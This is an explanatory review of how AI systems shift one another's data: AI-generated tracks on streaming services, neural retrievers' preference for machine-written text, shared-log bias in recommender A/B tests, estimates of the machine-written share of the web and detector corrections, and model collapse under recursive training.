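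A service can undo the specialisation by buying data from outside its own audience, but users may not benefit. Kwon (2022), in *Competition over data*, found in simulations that such purchases made the individual predictors better and more alike, but could worsen the predictions users received. In the example above, this would happen if both services retrained on a random sample of all listeners. New songs would then make up half of each service's recommendations. Each service would do better on a random listener, but every listener's loss would return to 0.25.

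This evidence comes from theory and simulation. Dean and colleagues used Californian census records to model six racial groups, but the task was predicting commuting times, and they simulated the switching between services. Researchers would need to follow the same people across several real streaming services to establish how strongly those services specialise in this way.

### Generated songs in the catalogue

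A catalogue can change much faster than what people listen to. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, yet these tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams. The counts come from Deezer's own detector, which Deezer also sells to other companies, and omit any AI tracks it misses.

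The number of new tracks matters because a recommender has no clicks for a new song and must first try it out on some listeners. If a service gave every new track the same number of trials, more than half of the trials on a peak day would go to generated music. Human musicians' songs would get fewer trials, so the recommender would learn less about them. Listeners couldn't easily identify the generated songs by ear, since 97% of people in a survey for Deezer failed to tell generated songs from a human one in a blind test.

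Deezer detected more than 42 million AI-generated tracks between January 2025 and August 2026, and it excludes them from its recommendations. It plans to add an option by the end of 2026 that lets users remove them from search results. The remaining plays come from people who searched for a track or already had it in a playlist, and from fraud. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, and it doesn't pay royalties on streams it detects as fraudulent. A recommender trained on these plays could learn from fraudulent streams as if they reflected listeners' tastes.

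### Search models that prefer machine-written text

Generated text may also have an advantage over human text in search rankings. A neural search model turns a query and each text into lists of numbers, then ranks the texts by how well their lists match the query's. Some of these models rank machine-written text above human text with the same meaning, a tendency called source bias.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, discovered this bias by having the language model Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages. The rewrites kept the original meaning, so they counted as relevant to the same queries. When the researchers searched the original and rewritten collections separately, the results were about equally good. The search model TAS-B, for example, put a relevant abstract first for 52.7% of queries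 among the originals and 50.7% among the rewrites.

The bias appeared when they mixed the two collections. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the experiment and added models at an earlier stage of training. The table shows how often a relevant abstract of each kind came first in the mixed collection:

| Search model | Human-written | Rewritten by Llama 2 |
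|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| TAS-B | 20.0% | 31.7% |
| Contriever, after training on MS MARCO | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| Contriever, before training on MS MARCO | 27.7% | 22.7% |

MS MARCO is a large public dataset of queries and relevant passages that developers commonly use to train search models. Before training on MS MARCO, Contriever favoured human text, while other models favoured either human or AI-generated text depending on the collection. Xion and Nejdl conclude that source bias comes from training and isn't inherent in neural search.

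Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, reached the same conclusion with 13 search models and 14 collections. The five models trained mainly on labelled search results favoured machine-written text on every collection, though not always significantly. The other eight had mixed preferences. One of them, SimCSE, favoured human text on 13 of the 14 collections, but on none of them after training on MS MARCO. The preference for machine-written text persisted when Huang and colleagues lengthened the machine-written passages, so brevity alone doesn't explain it.

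It is less clear why training has this effect. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) proposes that search models overrate text with low perplexity, meaning text whose next word is easy for a language model to predict, as is usually true of machine-written text. But perplexity alone is a poor explanation. Xion and Nejdl found that perplexity agreed with relevance hardly more often than chance. Across 57.6 million pairs of queries and texts, Huang and colleagues found correlations between perplexity and ranking scores no stronger than −0.033, which would account for about 0.1% of the variation.

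Huang and colleagues propose a broader explanation for why search models favour machine-written text. In the MS MARCO dataset, passages marked as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest and to use slightly more specific words. Machine-written text differs from human text in the same ways, so a search model that learns to use these features as a shortcut for relevance can favour it. Removing the corresponding component from the models' embeddings reduced the bias, as did choosing training examples in which relevant and irrelevant passages were equally fluent.

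If they are right, source bias is a clear example of distribution shift caused by other systems. Fluency was some guide to relevance in a collection from 2016, but it became a worse one once language models could write fluently about anything, even though the search models hadn't changed.

In these experiments, the human author loses readers, but a searcher who gets the rewritten text loses little because it means the same as the original. Searchers are worse off only if the fluent text is also less accurate, which the experiments weren't designed to test. The experiments also used public research models rather than commercial search engines, many of which may still rely partly on matching words. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that word-matching methods don't consistently rank either kind of text higher. How much the bias matters in practice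 also depends on how much of the web is now written by language models.

### Two recommenders in one company

A company usually tests a new recommender by giving it to a random group of users while the rest keep the old one. If both recommenders retrain on the same log of clicks, each also learns from the other's users. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias.

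Suppose recommender A tries out many new videos, while B sticks to known favourites. Before any learning from the log, A gets 6 clicks per 100 recommendations and B gets 8. A's log reveals which new videos are good, and a full log of this kind would add 6 clicks to either recommender. B's log adds nothing. These invented numbers, put into Brennan and colleagues' model, give:

| | Clicks for A | Clicks for B | A's apparent advantage |
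|---|---|---|---|
| Each recommender used for the whole site | 12 | 8 | +4 |
| Test with half the users each, shared log | 9 | 11 | −2 |
| Test with half the users each, separate logs | 9 | 8 | +1 |

With a shared log, B benefits from A's discoveries but avoids A's failures, so the company would choose the worse recommender. Separate logs show that A is better but understate its advantage, because A learns from only half as many users as it would after a full launch. The error can be larger if one group is much smaller than the other. A company can avoid this added error by comparing two equal groups and leaving its remaining users out of the analysis.

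Brennan and colleagues simulated two other remedies. A company can divide the videos as well as the users, so that neither group sees the other's videos, or it can assign whole clusters of similar users to one recommender. In the main comparison, dividing both users and videos reduced the bias most and clustering reduced it least. Clustering doesn't deprive the recommenders of data, but it makes the results less precise. Without any remedy, the worst estimates overstated how often users accepted recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) warns that running two recommenders in complete isolation is often infeasible.

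Further evidence comes from a test on a recommender with millions of users. The test assigned whole countries to either the old or the new version, and the new version recommended more recently published content. Users also began to watch more recent content in countries that kept the old version but had similar interests to the countries with the new one. This would be expected if clicks from the countries with the new version had changed the old recommender through the shared log. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully rigorous, since countries with similar interests may have followed the same trends for other reasons.

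## How much web text is now written by language models

Recent estimates of the share of web text written by language models range from a tenth to a half. The studies differ mainly in which pages they cover. A page from 2015 can't contain text from ChatGPT, so the share is much higher among new pages than across the web as a whole.

Most researchers take web pages from the Internet Archive or from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies billions of public pages about once a month. They then run the text through a detector, a program that estimates from the wording whether a language model wrote or edited it.

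### What each study counted

For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), Dolezal, Alam and colleagues sampled English pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. Their detector classed about 35% of the pages from the end of that period as generated or assisted by AI. Some of these pages were probably not new when they were first saved, so the share among new pages may have been higher.

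In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 English pages of any age from Common Crawl's July 2026 archive and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. But according to the study's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry such a date, so the 35% figure is based on at most 1,500 pages, and these aren't a random subset.

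The highest estimate comes from the marketing agency Graphite, whose *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, all with a publication date and a label in their code marking them as articles. The share that was mostly AI-generated reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* points out that many articles now have both human and machine authors, which makes a two-way split somewhat artificial.

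*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages, from 2019 to August 2026. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) instead classified whole sites, counting a site only if most of its text appeared to be machine-written.

| Study | What it counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages | Mid-2025 | 35% |
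| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | 24% |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in 2026 | Early 2026 | 20.9% |

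### How the estimates fit together

The two Pew figures are consistent if a little over a quarter of English pages are new, since 35% of 28% is about 10%. Graphite's figure is higher than the other two figures for new pages, but it covers only articles, excluding pages such as contact pages and forum threads.

The machine-written share of the whole web can keep rising while the share among new articles stays flat. Suppose 10 of 100 pages are machine-written, and every year 20 pages disappear at random and are replaced by 20 new ones, half of them machine-written. The number of machine-written pages rises from 10 to 18 in the first year, then to about 24 in the second and 30 in the third.

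Growth slows in this example, but Visokay and colleagues found that it sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 since then. The earlier period includes months when few new pages were machine-written, which explains part of the difference. Site owners may also be using language models to write pages other than articles or to rewrite old pages, and Graphite's count would include neither.

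The Pew study is harder to reconcile with Visokay and colleagues' figure of 32.8% for English pages alone. Both studies used Common Crawl and the same open version of the Pangram detector, only a month apart. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text, which removed 42% of all captures. If that proportion holds for English pages and none of the omitted pages were machine-written, the machine-written share of all English pages would be 19%, still nearly twice the Pew figure.

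The rest of the gap must come from the methods. Only Visokay and colleagues corrected for pages the detector missed. They extracted the main text of each page, while the Pew researchers used Common Crawl's plain-text files, which usually include menus and footers. The two teams also set different cut-offs for the detector. Neither team ran both methods on the same pages, so we don't know how much each difference matters, but 10% is probably too low.

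Most of the growth has come from sites with a low PageRank, a score that is higher for sites with many links from other well-linked sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by this score. Machine-written text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union, and on 27.5% in the bottom tier. The two lowest tiers, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, accounted for 78.8% of the growth since December 2021. They also contain 70.5% of the pages, so they would have accounted for most of the growth even if the share of machine-written pages had risen equally in every tier.

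Readers may see more or less of this text than its share of the web implies. He and Govindan sent 10,000 how-to questions to Bing in 2025, and for 43.8% of them, at least one of the top ten results came from a mostly machine-written site. These sites ranked about as high as others. Graphite reports that AI-generated articles largely don't appear in Google or ChatGPT, and suspects that publishers stopped increasing their output for this reason. Both findings could be right, since they cover different search engines.

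### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-written pages that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human-written pages that it correctly leaves unflagged. If the true share of machine-written pages is $p$, the flagged share is

$$f = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

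$$p = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 34% of pages. The true share is then $0.32/0.88$, or about 36%. Of 1,000 pages, 364 are machine-written. The detector misses 37 of these and wrongly flags 13 of the 636 human-written pages, so the uncorrected figure is too low. When machine-written text is rare, the uncorrected figure is too high. If the same detector flags 5% of pages, the true share is 3.4%, and people wrote nearly 40% of the flagged pages.

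Almost every web page from before 2022 that a detector flags as machine-written must be a false alarm, because capable language models were not yet in wide use. Visokay and colleagues had set their main detector to flag 1% of human writing in standard test collections, but it flagged 4.5% of the pre-2022 pages in English and 28.5% of those that combined English with another language. To check that the flagged pages weren't early machine-written text, they ran a newer commercial detector on 20,100 of the pre-2022 pages, and it flagged two.

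Researchers have to measure a detector's sensitivity on text they know to be machine-written, so they can't use old pages for this. The text must also be new to the detector. When Visokay and colleagues excluded a collection that resembled the main detector's training data, the detector's measured sensitivity for English fell from 0.90 to 0.73. Keeping that collection would have made the estimated share of machine-written pages about 20% too low. For other languages, the measured sensitivity was only 0.36 on text from 2023 models, so the estimate that 17% of non-English pages are machine-written is much less certain.

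The correction doesn't work if sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, because the detector then flags human and machine text about equally often. Visokay and colleagues' second detector, Binoculars, came close to this on real web pages, so their overall estimate depends mostly on one detector.

### Why detectors age

He and Govindan developed their method in mid-2025, also using Binoculars, and it detected nearly all the sites they had made with an AI tool from Wix, a website company. After Wix overhauled the tool in September 2026, the method detected none of 67 new sites. It also missed every site they generated with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. The detector hadn't changed, but other companies' models now produced text that it scored as human. Distribution shift caused by other AI systems therefore also affects the tools researchers use to measure it.

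As a detector ages, a steady share of model-written text can look like a declining one. If the true share stays at 36% while sensitivity drops from 0.90 to 0.60, the detector flags 23% of pages, and a correction that uses the old sensitivity gives 24%. In He and Govindan's data, the share peaked at 25.0% among sites first archived in early 2025 and then dipped. They suspect newer models caused the dip, and they treat their figures as lower bounds. A commercial detector from Pangram recognised all 67 new Wix sites, but running it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

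Ageing detectors are less likely to explain Graphite's plateau, because the three it used missed at most 4.9% of test articles from GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. But the test didn't include machine drafts that a person had rewritten, which may have become more common.

Human writing changes too. If people pick up phrases from chatbots, as podcast speakers did for a time with "delve", a detector may start to flag text they wrote themselves. Pages from before 2022 can't show this. Visokay and colleagues allowed for one change in each error rate after 2021, but flags alone can't distinguish a less sensitive detector from a smaller amount of machine-written text. They had to assume how large such a change was likely to be, and their narrow range of 22.9% to 24.4% depends on that assumption. (Watermarks, hidden signals that some developers add to their models' output, would make detection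 less of a guess.)

### How the new text differs

Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-generated or AI-assisted pages were more similar to one another in meaning than human-written pages were. On a scale where 1 means practically the same meaning, the average similarity between two pages was 0.070 for the AI group and 0.053 for the human-written group. The first figure is about a third higher, but both are low because two random web pages rarely discuss the same subject. The groups differed much more in tone, with average positive sentiment scores of 0.70 for the AI group and 0.34 for the human-written group.

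Language models may not be the cause of all of this. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive behind 79.6% of mostly machine-written sites and 59.9% of the others. Businesses tend to write cheerfully about a limited range of subjects whether or not they use AI. A fairer test would compare human and machine text from the same kinds of site.

False statements did not become significantly more common as AI text spread, although three-quarters of the Americans surveyed by Dolezal and colleagues believed they had encountered more of them. A moderate rise could easily have gone undetected, because fifty people each assessed claims from only five articles, or fewer than eight articles for each month of the study.

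Dolezal and colleagues also found no significant trend towards a uniform style, but their test was crude: they measured how many three-character sequences two pages had in common. Bestvater and colleagues counted specific writing habits on pages published since ChatGPT's release. Between 2023 and 2026, em dashes and a set of words characteristic of AI writing became about twice as frequent, and commas before the last item of a list rose by 63%. These counts don't depend on a detector, but they can't distinguish AI writing from human imitation of it.

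### From a web page to a training set

Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, supplied more than 80% of the tokens (words or parts of words) that OpenAI used for GPT-3, according to *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025). Before training a model on these pages, developers usually extract the text, check the language, remove pages that seem too short or badly written, and delete duplicates.

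He and Govindan used similar filters to choose pages for their detector, including rules designed for preparing training data. Of 50 million pages, 92% had English text and 32% also had at least 200 tokens. The quality rules reduced this to 27%, and removing pages that mostly repeated others on the same site left 21%.

If filters remove four-fifths of all pages, the share of machine-written text in what remains depends on which pages they remove. Suppose that 240 of 1,000 pages are machine-written. If the filters keep 30% of these and 20% of the others, 72 machine-written and 152 human-written pages remain, and the share rises from 24% to 32%. If they instead keep 20% of the machine-written pages and 30% of the others, the share falls to 17%.

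Excluding short pages probably raises the measured share of machine-written text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30.2% of pages with 300 words or more contain machine-written text, about twice the figure for shorter pages. Crawler blocking may also raise the share, because popular sites block AI crawlers more often than other sites do, and well-linked sites contain the least machine-written text.

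Some quality filters may also favour machine-written text, because developers train a small model on examples of good and bad pages, and the good examples can be machine-written. For *GneissWeb* (2025), a filtered web dataset, a language model had written 190,000 of the 200,000 good examples. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a filter from another project, DCLM, trained with model-written instructions as good examples and ordinary web pages as bad ones. Style can also affect the scores given by filters for educational text. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a page in Wikipedia's style can raise its score enough to pass the filter.

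Other filters also reduce the amount of machine-written text. *Fanar* (2025) removed text with low perplexity, which language models tend to produce, in the last stage of training its Arabic model. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined pages of random words that website owners use to trap AI crawlers, and found that the filters behind FineWeb, a large public dataset, kept only 3.0% of them. Fluent text from a modern language model is much harder than such gibberish to tell from good human writing.

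Developers can also change the share by choosing older data. Of the 71 crawls that Visokay and colleagues used, 35 took place before ChatGPT's release, so a dataset that combined all of them would contain far less machine-written text than the latest crawl alone. Some developers add machine-written text on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes using language models to rephrase web pages as training documents, over ten million of them in one configuration. A developer knows about these additions and can remove them, whereas machine-written pages from the web usually arrive unmarked. (What either kind does to a model trained on it is a separate question.)

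Developers vary widely in what they disclose about their training data. *From Data to Device* (2026) explains how the developers of a German model scored their training text, and reports that 53% of it counted as non-educational. This disclosure is unusually specific, but a low quality score doesn't show whether a person or a machine wrote a page. Meta used a similar filter for Llama 3 but didn't release the details of how it trained the filter, according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*. Outsiders can search public datasets. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, for example, reports a search of more than 443 million FineWeb documents that found one page from a crawler trap. If a developer keeps its training data private, only the developer can run such a search or measure how much of the text is machine-written.

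## What training on other models' text does to a language model

Machine-written web pages can end up in the training data of any later language model, and that model's users then publish more such pages. Errors may therefore pass from one generation of models to the next and grow. How much they grow depends largely on how much human-written text developers keep in the training data or add to it.

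### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

A bell curve is about the simplest generative model there is. It has a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose a developer draws $n$ samples from a curve, fits a new curve to them, draws $n$ samples from the new curve, and so on. Maximum-likelihood fitting chooses the curve that makes the samples most probable. Its mean is the sample average $\bar{x}$, and its variance is the samples' average squared distance from $\bar{x}$, written $\hat\sigma^2$. For any set of samples,

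$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)^2 = \hat\sigma^2 + (\bar{x}-\mu)^2$$

The left side is $\sigma^2$ on average, and the last term is $\sigma^2/n$ on average, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2] = \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\sigma^2$$

Each generation multiplies the expected variance by this factor. With $n = 100$, the expected variance after 100 generations is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37% of the original. The other 63% has turned into error in the mean, which takes a small random step each generation, so the curve moves away from where it started as it narrows.

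A developer could correct the bias by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. The average variance across runs stays at the original level only because a few runs end up with very large variances. With 100 samples per generation, half of all runs have less than about 36% of the original variance left after 100 generations.

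### Why rare cases vanish first

Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and the next model trains on 1,000 documents that the current model wrote. Even if the current model reproduces the frequency exactly, there is a 37% chance that none of the documents contains the fact. For a fact in one of every 100 documents, the chance is 0.004%.

If each model only reproduces the frequencies in its training data, a fact missing from one model's training data can never return in later models. Shumailov and colleagues show that the samples eventually all become the same. Which sample survives is random, and one that made up 1% of the original data has a 1% chance of being the last one left.

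Real language models also give some probability to phrases they have never seen, which can preserve rare cases but can also add errors. The way developers generate text often makes the loss of rare cases worse. Many methods favour the most probable words, so even a perfect model would produce too much common text, as Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI*. A larger sample reduces sampling error but doesn't correct this bias.

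### The first experiments with language models

Shumailov and colleagues started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. The model then generated the next 64 tokens after every 64-token block of the articles, using a search for highly probable continuations. These continuations formed a dataset as large as the original. The researchers trained the next model on it and repeated the process with each new model.

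Models trained without any of the original text became worse at predicting real Wikipedia text, though they still did better than the model had before it was trained on any. When a random 10% of the original text was kept in each generation, the models got only slightly worse. In one example without the original text, the ninth-generation model continued a passage about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repeated phrases made the models even worse, doubling their perplexity.

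*Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) ran a similar test with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and also measured each model's entropy, which is how evenly it spread its predictions over the possible next words. Low entropy means little variety.

| Generation | Entropy, no real text | Perplexity, no real text | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity, 10% real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
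| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

Without real text, perplexity improved at first while variety was already falling, so a developer who checked only perplexity would have noticed the problem too late. With 10% real text, perplexity stayed close to its starting value, but variety still ended more than a third lower.

Zhang's results suggest that collapse can be reversed as long as human text is available, although Xie and Hu (2026) write in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that researchers generally consider it irreversible. In a separate run on simple stories, a full round of training with 10% real data brought the eighth-generation model to about the same perplexity as the second-generation one. A much shorter round with 0.5% real data left its perplexity about twice as high. A developer who has kept the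 old data can also start again from that data.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Both experiments discarded all or most of the original data in each generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each generation's output to everything collected before. For the bell curve, the expected variance then shrinks in generation $i$ by the factor

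$$1-\frac{1}{n\,i^2}$$

instead of $1-1/n$, because the new samples make up only a fraction $1/i$ of the data. With $n = 100$, the variance never falls below about 98% of the original, however many generations follow.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of inputs. The table gives the expected error as a multiple of the first model's error:

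| Generation | Old data replaced | Old data replaced by a growing synthetic dataset | New data added to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

When synthetic data replaces the earlier data, the error grows without limit, though more slowly if the synthetic dataset gets larger each time. When the data accumulates instead, the error never exceeds $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64) times the first model's error.

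They also trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Replacing the original stories with model-generated ones made the models worse, while adding generated stories to the originals left them as good as before or better. Generating a larger synthetic dataset without keeping the originals slowed the decline but didn't stop it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data but not the value of human writing. In a test with generated faces, accumulating data only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses disappeared.

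### Which assumption is closer to the real web

Accumulation is much closer to what developers do. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) examined published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi models and found that developers reuse old datasets and add newer web text. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Datasets can't keep growing at this rate, so Vu and colleagues think the most realistic assumption is that developers train on a sample of limited size from the accumulated data. Under that assumption, the share of old human text falls over time.

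People also keep writing new text. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) proves that without fresh data the samples all end up identical, but that with any steady share of it, however small, the distribution stays right on average and becomes noisier. For the bell curve, a larger share preserves more of the variance. If 10 of every 100 samples are fresh human data, the expected variance settles at about 95% of the original. If only one is, it settles at about 66%.

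Critics of the collapse warnings emphasize this difference. *Position: Multiple Definitions & Unrealistic Assumptions of Model Collapse* argues that some predictions rely on conditions that poorly match reality, and that developers can easily avoid several of the best-known scenarios.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) disputes the reassuring results, arguing that accumulation puts so much synthetic data into training that the final model does worse than one trained only on real data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, for maximum-likelihood fitting, accumulation prevents collapse under standard assumptions and with enough samples, even as the share of real data approaches zero. But it also constructs artificial cases that violate those assumptions, in which collapse can happen arbitrarily fast.

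Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) explains that the same results can count as collapse for one researcher and not for another. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for an error that keeps growing, so an error that levels off at 1.64 times its starting value doesn't qualify. But adding 99 generations of machine-written data still increased the error, while a hundred times as much human data would have reduced it to about a hundredth. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues cite earlier work in which as little as 1% synthetic data caused collapse, a figure that is hard to interpret without knowing which definition applies.

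For developers in 2026, comparing machine-written data with human data is probably the more useful standard. They can keep their old human text, so unlimited decline is unlikely. But when text from other people's models fills the web, they lose part of the benefit that new human text would have brought. Shumailov and colleagues therefore expect developers who collected their data before language models came into wide use to have an advantage.

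### Several models that learn from one another

A web crawl contains text from many companies' models, so a developer's training data depend on what other models learned earlier. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents these dependencies as a network, with an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first one's output. Human data and models that their developers no longer update have no incoming arrows.

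Wu and colleagues prove, for linear regression and a broad class of other statistical models, that a model collapses if none of its training data comes, directly or through other models, from a stable source such as human text. Any model that trains on its output also collapses. For example, if company A's model trains only on its own text and company B's trains on both human text and A's text, B's model collapses too, because the errors in A's text keep growing. To foresee this, company B would need to know what A's model trained on, as well as how much human text its own model uses. Models like A's are probably rare, since nearly all developers use some human text.

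Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, add strengths to the arrows. In each round, model $i$ becomes the model $\theta$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real},\,i}[\log p_\theta(x)] + \lambda_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{model }j}[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability the model gives to an example $x$. The first average is over developer $i$'s real data, and the others are over the output of each model $j$ from the previous round. The number $\lambda_i$ is the weight on synthetic data relative to real data, and $w_{ij}$ is the share of the synthetic data that comes from model $j$.

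Even if models settle at a point where retraining changes nothing, a small disturbance might push them away from it. Wei and colleagues give each model an amplification factor $\beta_i$, which measures how strongly a disturbance in its synthetic data changes the retrained model and increases with $\lambda_i$. Small disturbances die out if the matrix with entries $\beta_i w_{ij}$ has a spectral radius below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which each multiplication by the matrix eventually scales a disturbance. This condition resembles the condition $\rho < 1$ for retraining predictive models.

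Suppose A's model has a factor of 1.4 and B's has a factor of 0.5. If A's model trained only on its own synthetic text, it would fail the test. If each model takes half its synthetic text from itself and half from the other, the spectral radius is $(1.4+0.5)/2 = 0.95$, so the pair is stable. But if B's developer then uses more machine-written text and its factor rises to 0.7, the spectral radius becomes 1.05 and neither model has the guarantee, although A's developer has changed nothing. Failing the test doesn't prove that the models will drift away. For the guarantee to hold, the product of the terms $\beta_i w_{ij}$ around every closed loop in the network must be less than 1, so a single loop can remove the guarantee for the whole group.

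### Variety within models and across them

Training on one another's output can preserve variety within each model while making the models more alike. In a simple example, four bell curves are each refitted every generation to a separate set of 100 samples from the four curves' combined output. This pool loses only $1/400$ of its expected variance per generation because the curves are fitted to 400 samples in total. After 100 generations, each curve has about 77% of its original variance, compared with 37% if each had been fitted only to its own output. But the four curves are nearly identical, whereas isolated curves would have drifted apart as they narrowed. If all four curves were fitted to the same 100 samples, the pool's variance would shrink as fast as a single curve's.

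Wei and colleagues measure the loss of variety across models that start with different real data. If they share data symmetrically and fit it perfectly, the variance between the models' average outputs is at most

$$\frac{1}{(1+\lambda\mu_2)^2}$$

times the variance between their real datasets. The number $\mu_2$ is larger when the network is better connected. For two models with equal weights on real and synthetic data, half of the synthetic data coming from each model, $\mu_2$ is 1 and only a quarter of the variance remains. If each takes just a tenth of its synthetic data from the other, 69% remains.

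To test the theory, Wei and colleagues retrained four image generators on mixtures of photographs and generated images. In every network, the generators' output matched real images less well when they trained on more synthetic data. In a second test, each generator had photographs of different animals or vehicles, and the differences between generators mostly faded faster in denser networks. Generators that trained in isolation stayed different, but the researchers attribute this to instability rather than useful variety.

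In the closest experiment with language models, Vu and colleagues trained three copies of OPT-350m, another small Meta model, on different sets of questions. One set covered physics, chemistry and biology, another school science, and the third school mathematics. Over 15 generations, each copy trained on its own questions, general text and the output of all three models in varying proportions. Without the shared output, a model had a loss of about 3 on another model's subject, compared with about 2 for the model trained on that subject. When half the new training data came from the shared output, both had a loss of about 2.

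The models learned from each other's private data without receiving it directly, and their performance became more alike. But the prompts for the generated text came from the private question sets, so some of what spread may have been human-written questions. When the models trained only on generated text, their errors tended to rise. Vu and colleagues added no new human text after the start, which makes the test harsher than the real web in that respect.

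### Synthetic text that improves models

Machine-written text often improves a model when developers add it on purpose. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 rewrite web pages of moderate quality, then used a filter to keep the best 10% of the rewrites. Adding these to the best original pages raised the average score across 22 tasks by 1.0 percentage points for a 1-billion-parameter model and by 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. About 82% of the added texts came from pages that the usual filter would have thrown away.

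Training only on the rewrites gave worse results than training only on the best original pages. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 36.2 when trained on original pages alone, 36.4 on an equal mixture of originals and rewrites, and 37.5 on a mixture with 40% rewrites.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* compares ways of rewriting web pages for training. Models trained only on high-quality web pages scored an average of 11.8 over 12 tests. When half the training text consisted of such pages rewritten as mathematics problems with solutions, the average rose to 15.3. Extracting the pages' knowledge as plain passages left the average at 11.8. A generator with 1 billion parameters worked about as well as one with 27 billion, so the benefit seems to come more from the new form than from a larger model's knowledge.

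These results don't contradict the collapse experiments. The rewriting model works from a web page, so its output can include rare facts from that page, and developers mix this output with original text. They also don't usually repeat the process over many generations of models. Unmarked machine-written pages on the web lack these safeguards, though some of their authors check and edit them.

### How selection and outside checks change the result

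Selection helps when it adds information that the model lacks. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions to easy problems, of which 90% are right, and 1,000 to hard ones, of which 10% are right. Without filtering, half the training examples would be wrong. A program that checks the answers would keep only the correct solutions, 900 to easy problems and 100 to hard ones. But hard problems would then make up a tenth of the data instead of half, so the developer would have to generate more solutions to hard problems to keep the balance. Filtering for quality can speed up the loss of rare cases unless someone also checks for variety.

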